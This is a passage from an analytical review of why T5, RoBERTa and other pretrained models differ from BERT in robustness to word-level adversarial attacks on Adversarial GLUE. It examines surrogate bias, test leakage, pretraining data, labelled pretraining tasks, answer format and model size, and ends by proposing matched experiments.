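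The choice of surrogates also favors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Wang, Chen and colleagues made new examples by attacking three open decoder-only models, GPT-4's RTE accuracy dropped from 88.8% to between 45% and 52%. They describe no human check of the new labels, so some of that drop probably comes from attacks that changed the correct answer. But all three sets came from the same procedure, yet GPT-4's scores on them differ widely. On QQP, it scored 23.1% on examples made against Alpaca, 51.0% on those made against StableVicuna and 68.8% on those made against Vicuna. Changing only the surrogate moved GPT-4's score by up to 46 points, twice the gap between BERT and T5 on RTE.

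Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested more models, including Flan-T5, on the small public part of AdvGLUE. Their "attack success rate" is the share of items a model got wrong. ChatGPT did best, missing 24.7% of the RTE items, 32.2% of MNLI and 18.0% of QQP. Flan-T5 missed 56.8%, 48.8% and 59.0%, respectively.

The Flan-T5 results for RTE and QQP are almost certainly useless. The error rates, 56.8% on RTE and 59.0% on QQP, are what a model would get by always answering "entailment" or "equivalent", because 46 of the 81 public RTE items are not entailments and 46 of the 78 public QQP items are not equivalent. Either Flan-T5 gave the same answer every time or the software recorded the same answer every time. Zhu and colleagues' 84% for Flan-T5-large on ordinary RTE pairs suggests that the fault lay in the prompt or the software.

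### Leaked test items

AdvGLUE's public part has been online since 2021, and the rest, its test set, was hidden until 25 January 2024. BERT and the original T5 were pretrained before any of it was published, and the GPT models in *DecodingTrust* predate the release of the test set. More recent web text may include the altered sentences with their answers, so a high score from a language model trained on it is hard to interpret. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, still includes 576 AdvGLUE items, which is exactly the size of the public part without the mismatched MNLI pairs.

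The unaltered GLUE pairs have been public for even longer than AdvGLUE, but there is some evidence that having seen them doesn't help much. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed or shuffled words in MNLI and ANLI pairs, then checked whether four open models performed better when the premise appeared in a public collection of pretraining text. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and these pointed in both directions. However, the check finds only exact copies, and not all four models were trained on that collection. The study also covers only leaked originals, whereas a model that has seen an AdvGLUE item has seen the attacked sentence itself with the correct label.

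New sentences are safer for testing current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 inference pairs with the help of two language models, using Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, and volunteers checked the labels. Nobody has run a word-level attack on those pairs yet. On another recent test set, *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points, even for the largest models.

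## What the differences say about pretraining, architecture and size

T5-Large scores far above BERT-Large on Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), but the models differ in at least seven ways, and the gap alone doesn't show which differences matter. The table lists how strong the evidence is that each difference affects robustness to changed words. "Supported" means several comparisons agree and the obvious alternative explanations fail. "Suggestive" means the results point one way but could have another explanation. "Untested" means the comparisons below don't isolate the difference.

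| Difference | BERT | T5 | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | about 137 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia | about a trillion tokens of web pages | suggestive |
| Pretraining objective | masked tokens and next-sentence prediction | span corruption | untested |
| Labelled tasks in pretraining | none | several, including MNLI, RTE and MRPC | suggestive, for RTE only |
| Architecture | encoder only | encoder and decoder | untested |
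| Parameters | 110 or 340 million | 60 million to 11 billion | suggestive, for some tasks only |
| Tokenizer | about 30,000 pieces | about 32,000 pieces | untested |
| Form of the answer | output layer | generated label word | untested for T5 |

The evidence supports the claim that the pretraining recipe as a whole affects robustness, but not that any single difference between the models does. The best evidence comes from comparing BERT with RoBERTa rather than with T5.

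### From BERT to RoBERTa

RoBERTa-Large has the same architecture as BERT-Large and almost the same number of parameters, but it was pretrained on about sixteen times as many tokens, without next-sentence prediction and with a larger vocabulary. On AdvGLUE, Wang, Xu and colleagues report averages of 33.7 for BERT, 50.2 for RoBERTa and 56.8 for T5. RoBERTa scores 16.5 points higher than BERT, while T5 scores only 6.6 points higher than RoBERTa, although it adds a decoder, has twice as many parameters and uses a different pretraining objective.

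The way the examples were chosen doesn't explain RoBERTa's lead over BERT. Two of the three surrogate models were RoBERTas, so the selection should have lowered RoBERTa's scores at least as much as BERT's.

Fine-tuning could explain part of the difference between BERT and RoBERTa. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI for four epochs in batches of 256 pairs, and RoBERTa for ten epochs in batches of 64. With 392,702 training pairs, that comes to about 6,100 updates for BERT and 61,000 for RoBERTa, at the same learning rate. On RTE, BERT got about 100 updates and RoBERTa about 390. T5 had the same schedule as RoBERTa, so fine-tuning could also explain part of the difference between BERT and T5.

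In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three encoders in the same way, on only 64 labelled examples per class, and tested them on ordinary GLUE data and on AdvGLUE.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI matched, ordinary / AdvGLUE, % | SST-2, ordinary / AdvGLUE, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 334 million | 57.8 / 35.5 | 89.8 / 29.9 |
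| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 77.5 / 53.5 | 93.5 / 58.8 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 235 million | 77.5 / 51.6 | 94.4 / 54.1 |

On movie reviews, RoBERTa leads BERT by about 4 points on ordinary data and by 29 on AdvGLUE, so most of its AdvGLUE lead comes from robustness. The MNLI results are less clear, because RoBERTa's lead is 18 points on AdvGLUE, where BERT's 35.5% is barely better than guessing among three labels, and was already 20 points on ordinary pairs.

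Nookala and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa held up better because its pretraining masked whole words. This is doubtful, since standard RoBERTa masks individual tokens, much as BERT does.

Live attacks on the base models show a much smaller benefit. In Wang and Lin's tests, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was higher than BERT's by 1.2 points on SST-2, 2.8 on a second movie-review set and 3.8 on MRPC, but 1.7 points lower on the inference set SciTail. All but the SciTail scores were under 10%, which leaves little room for a difference. Under the tighter limit that Yin and colleagues set for learner errors, RoBERTa was clearly ahead on both MRPC and MNLI. The pretraining recipe therefore matters, but the size of its effect depends heavily on the test.

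It is harder to say which part of the pretraining recipe helps, though the usual candidate is the amount and variety of text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on another. BERT-Base trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa handled such shifts better than BERT-Large, and they suggested RoBERTa's larger body of pretraining text as a reason.

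Hendrycks and colleagues also gave a reason to doubt that a large quantity of pretraining text is enough to make a model robust. BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion distinct tokens and GloVe, an older set of word vectors, on about 840 billion, yet models built on such vectors lost more accuracy when the kind of text changed. The study included no attacks, because Hendrycks and colleagues considered adversarial examples often remote from real-world performance. A model that handles an unfamiliar style of writing can still fail when an attacker searches for its weak points.

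### ELECTRA and the pretraining objective

ELECTRA did far worse than guessing on AdvGLUE's MNLI and RTE tasks, even though it was pretrained to spot replaced words, which sounds like good preparation for a word-level attack.

ELECTRA did at least as well as RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, which include examples from the same word-level attacks. If learning to spot replaced tokens made a model fragile, it should have hurt ELECTRA on these tasks too. Either mixed-up inference labels or a failed training run would produce this pattern. ELECTRA's pretraining data also differed from BERT's, as Wang, Xu and colleagues note, so even reliable scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective.

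The pretraining objective could make a classifier either more or less robust to word-level attacks. A model that detects an odd word might discount it and rely on the rest of the sentence, or it might give the word too much weight. ELECTRA's results don't show which happens, and they are even weaker evidence about span corruption, which trains a model to fill gaps rather than to detect odd words.

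Raffel and colleagues compared pretraining objectives only on ordinary accuracy. BERT and RoBERTa are both trained to predict masked tokens, yet their AdvGLUE scores differ by 16.5 points, so models with the same main objective can differ widely in robustness.

### Where T5 beats RoBERTa

T5's 6.6-point lead over RoBERTa on AdvGLUE varies widely by task. The overall score weights the five tasks equally, so the lead can be divided among them. The MNLI score is the mean of its two halves, and the QQP score is the mean of accuracy and F1.

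| Task | RoBERTa-Large | T5-Large | T5's lead | Contribution to the overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| MNLI | 45.2 | 43.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| RTE | 45.4 | 62.8 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| QNLI | 52.5 | 57.6 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| QQP | 49.5 | 59.4 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

More than half of T5's lead comes from RTE, which has only 304 of the test set's 4,978 items. On MNLI, the largest task, T5 is slightly behind.

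Much of T5's lead over RoBERTa on QQP may come from template-based questions about time and negation rather than from resistance to attacks. T5 answered 69.0% of these questions correctly, while RoBERTa answered 37.8%. They make up 65 of the 422 QQP items, so if the 31-point gap held on QQP, it would account for nearly 5 of the 6 points by which T5 leads in accuracy there. By the same reasoning, they would account for about half of T5's lead on QNLI. RTE contains no such questions, so they can't explain T5's 17-point lead there.

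### Earlier training on labelled inference data

One possible explanation is the labelled data in T5's pretraining. RTE's training set is very small for learning what "entailment" means, but T5 had already trained on it and on the much larger MNLI before fine-tuning.

It had seen RTE's pairs many times. T5's pretraining ran for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, about 2.05 billion sequences in total. For T5-Large, the sampling counted the unlabelled text as 8.66 million examples. Suppose the labelled sets together held no more than another 8.66 million examples. Each RTE training pair then came up at least

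2.05 billion / 17.3 million ≈ 118 times.

BERT saw each of those pairs ten times, all during fine-tuning.

T5 can also reuse what it learns about a label across tasks, because MNLI, RTE and QNLI all use the word "entailment" as a label. A BERT classifier's output layer starts untrained and has to learn both RTE labels from RTE alone.

If this explanation is right, T5 should gain most where labelled data are scarce and a related task has plenty. That fits the results on RTE, and also those on MNLI, where every model trains on all 393,000 pairs and T5 has no lead over RoBERTa. Results from Nookala and colleagues are also consistent with it. When they increased the labelled MNLI examples from 16 to 256 per class, ALBERT's ordinary accuracy rose by 14 points but its AdvGLUE score rose by only 4.5, so labels beyond the first few apparently add little robustness on MNLI.

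Evidence is mixed on whether labelled pretraining improves ordinary accuracy. Raffel and colleagues found no benefit from their mixture. *ExT5* (Aribandi, Tay and colleagues, 2021) combined span corruption with 107 labelled tasks and beat strong T5 baselines on SuperGLUE and on several tasks outside its mixture. The choice and number of tasks may therefore matter.

The main evidence against the hypothesis is that ALBERT and DeBERTa beat T5 on AdvGLUE's RTE items without labelled tasks in their pretraining. They might still have been trained on MNLI, since researchers sometimes fine-tune on MNLI before RTE, as the SuperGLUE study did for one of its BERT models. Wang, Xu and colleagues used the models' official training scripts but don't say whether any RTE model was fine-tuned on MNLI first. BERT probably wasn't, because its score on ordinary RTE is close to the SuperGLUE study's score for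 BERT trained on RTE alone and well below the score for BERT trained on MNLI first.

Comparing ordinary and adversarial RTE scores suggests a simpler explanation for T5's lead over RoBERTa. SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT in the table are fine-tuning methods meant to improve robustness.

| Model | Ordinary RTE, % | AdvGLUE RTE, % |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 69.0 | 40.5 |
| BERT-Large with SMART | 69.7 | 38.2 |
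| RoBERTa-Large with InfoBERT | 74.0 | 39.5 |
| T5-Large | 84.1 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 86.6 | 45.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large with FreeLB | 86.7 | 62.2 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.3 | 78.9 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 90.3 | 23.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large with SMART | 91.0 | 70.4 |

Eight of the ten rows, including T5's, fit a pattern in which models below 75% on ordinary RTE score about 40% on AdvGLUE, and models above 84% score between 62% and 79%. The exceptions are ELECTRA and plain RoBERTa, so the 17-point gap between T5 and RoBERTa looks more like an unusually bad result for RoBERTa than an unusually good one for T5.

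The FreeLB result supports this. The FreeLB model uses the same pretrained RoBERTa and has almost the same ordinary accuracy, but it beats plain RoBERTa on AdvGLUE by 16.8 points, nearly as much as T5 does. The gain may come from FreeLB training, but chance differences between fine-tuning runs seem at least as likely, because the FreeLB model scored 31.6% on matched MNLI, far below plain RoBERTa's 50.8%.

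Surrogate bias could contribute slightly to the 17-point gap. Wang, Xu and colleagues exempted distracting additions and human-written items from their filters. About 71% of the RTE items went through the filter that kept only examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa, compared with 59% of the MNLI items. RoBERTa should therefore be at a somewhat greater disadvantage on RTE, but this difference is too small to produce the gap by itself.

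T5's earlier exposure to labelled data remains a plausible partial cause of its 22-point gap with BERT on AdvGLUE, but how much it explains is unknown. A direct test would be to fine-tune two versions each of BERT and T5.1.1, which had no labelled pretraining data, one on RTE alone and the other on MNLI followed by RTE, and then attack all four. If the hypothesis is right, the MNLI step should make both models more robust.

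### Decoder, tokenizer and form of the answer

T5's decoder can attend to every input token's vector when it generates the label, while BERT's output layer receives only one vector. This might make T5 less dependent on any one word, but there is no strong reason to expect a large effect, because BERT's single vector already combines information from every token.

The AdvGLUE results give no sign that robustness requires a decoder. The encoder-only models ALBERT and DeBERTa average 59.2 and 60.9, both higher than T5. They also differ from T5 in almost everything else, so the comparison doesn't show that a decoder is useless. For decoder-only models, Yang and colleagues' results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues.

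The tokenizer should matter most for typos, because a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces. T5's vocabulary has 32,000 pieces, according to *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020), and BERT's has about 30,000, but the two tokenizers split words differently. BERT is weakest on typos. RoBERTa beats it by 25 points on TextBugger's examples, compared with 4 to 15 points on the three attacks that replace whole words.

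ELECTRA uses BERT's vocabulary but scored 45% on the typos, against BERT's 32%, even with ELECTRA's very poor inference results included. So the tokenizer can't be the whole reason for BERT's trouble with typos, and it is even less likely to be the reason for its trouble with synonyms.

The answer format is easier to vary. Nookala and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT-XXLarge on 64 examples per class, once with an ordinary output layer and once by having the model fill a blank between the two sentences with a word, such as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for MNLI. The second method is closer to what T5 does.

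| Form of the answer | Average on ordinary GLUE, % | Average on AdvGLUE, % | RTE, ordinary / AdvGLUE, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 66.2 | 50.9 | 56.9 / 53.3 |
| Word in a blank | 81.4 | 51.3 | 78.1 / 58.8 |

Answering with a word raised ordinary accuracy by 15 points but left the AdvGLUE average almost unchanged. That method also adds solved examples to the input, so the two methods differ in more than the form of the answer. Still, the result gives no reason to think that T5 is more robust because it writes its labels as words. Neither this test nor Yang and colleagues' test of output layers on OPT used T5.

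### Model size

Nookala and colleagues also compared four sizes of ALBERT, using the word-in-a-blank method and 64 examples per class. The drop is the share of its ordinary accuracy that each model loses on AdvGLUE.

| ALBERT size | MNLI matched, ordinary / AdvGLUE, % | Drop | SST-2, ordinary / AdvGLUE, % | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 12 million | 52.5 / 32.9 | 37% | 85.6 / 34.2 | 60% |
| Large, 18 million | 61.2 / 39.5 | 35% | 88.0 / 36.4 | 59% |
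| XLarge, 60 million | 67.4 / 39.3 | 42% | 89.3 / 45.7 | 49% |
| XXLarge, 235 million | 76.7 / 47.1 | 39% | 94.0 / 54.1 | 42% |

They conclude that larger encoders lose less accuracy on both tasks. This holds for SST-2 but not for MNLI, where the drop stays between 35% and 42% across sizes. The smallest model's drop understates the benefit of size, because its 32.9% on the altered pairs is no better than guessing and could hardly have been lower. Even so, the XLarge model did no better than the Large on those pairs. Differences of a few points also mean little, since the XXLarge model scored 47.1% in this comparison and 51.6% in the comparison with BERT and RoBERTa, under what appear to be the same settings.

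ALBERT's layers share parameters, so its parameter count also understates its size. Raffel and colleagues describe its best-performing variant as similar in size and architecture to T5-3B. ALBERT's win over T5-Large on AdvGLUE is therefore less surprising than it would seem from their parameter counts (235 million and 770 million, respectively).

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of size better. They used Pythia, a family of ten decoder-only models with the same design and pretraining text, and Qwen2.5, a newer and stronger family. They added an output layer to each model, fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of a task and then attacked it. The Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which covers every size of BERT and T5.

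Howe and colleagues' attacks add meaningless tokens and leave the original words unchanged. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient, appends ten tokens, then repeatedly uses the model's gradients to find promising changes to them and keeps the best one. Howe and colleagues set the attack's strength separately for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, which avoids the near-zero scores that make many BERT results hard to compare.

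On IMDB movie reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often as the model grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Size made no difference on a task that asks which of two words is longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the attack somewhat better on IMDB and on judging which of two conversations is more harmless, but not on spam.

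Adversarial training improved robustness more reliably than increasing model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

Size alone probably doesn't guarantee robustness in T5 either. The original finding came from models that covered the same range of sizes and differed in little else, and size affected T5's own results just as unevenly across tasks. The exact rates don't apply here, because the test on those models added ten nonsense tokens instead of replacing a word with a synonym, and none of the tasks was inference or paraphrase.

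Wang and Lin's largest encoder, BGE-M3, offers a small test of whether size helps against word replacement. It has 567 million parameters, against 124 million for RoBERTa-Base. Under TextFooler it scored 2 points higher than RoBERTa-Base on SciTail and 1 to 2 points lower on MRPC and both sets of movie reviews. Under TextBugger it did better on all four, by 1.5 to 6.5 points. BGE-M3 is also a multilingual model built to produce text embeddings, so it differs from RoBERTa in more than size. Its results give little support to the hope that a bigger classifier will resist synonym attacks because of its size.

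Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same when the kind of text changed. Larger BERT and ALBERT models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones when trained on one set of movie reviews and tested on another.

### What a matched comparison would need

The cleanest way to separate the effects of pretraining, architecture and size is to train models that differ in only one respect. Raffel and colleagues came close to this for ordinary accuracy. They trained a 220-million-parameter baseline with the same size and architecture as T5-Base on the same amount of text, a trillion tokens. The baseline scored 84.8 on GLUE and 73.9 on SuperGLUE, while T5-Base scored 86.0 and 75.6. Span corruption, labelled data in the pretraining mixture and changes to fine-tuning must account for the differences of one to two points. Attacking both models would show whether these changes affect robustness more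 than they affect accuracy.

Newer model families could separate the effects of architecture from those of training data. Ettin pairs encoder-only with decoder-only models trained on the same text, and T5Gemma turns decoder-only models into encoder-decoder ones through further pretraining. Fine-tuning Ettin's pairs on MNLI and attacking them with the same settings would test the joint effect of architecture and pretraining objective. Comparing T5Gemma with its parent models in the same way would come closer to testing the effect of adding an encoder, but it would need a control for the further pretraining.

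Such a study would also need many more fine-tuning runs than is usual. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two models, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about

2 × (2.8σ/δ)²

runs of each model. In Nookala and colleagues' five runs with the word-in-a-blank method, AdvGLUE scores on RTE had a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Part of that came from drawing new training examples for each run, so full fine-tuning may vary less. At 3.8 points, finding a 5-point difference between an encoder-only and an encoder-decoder model would take about nine runs of each.
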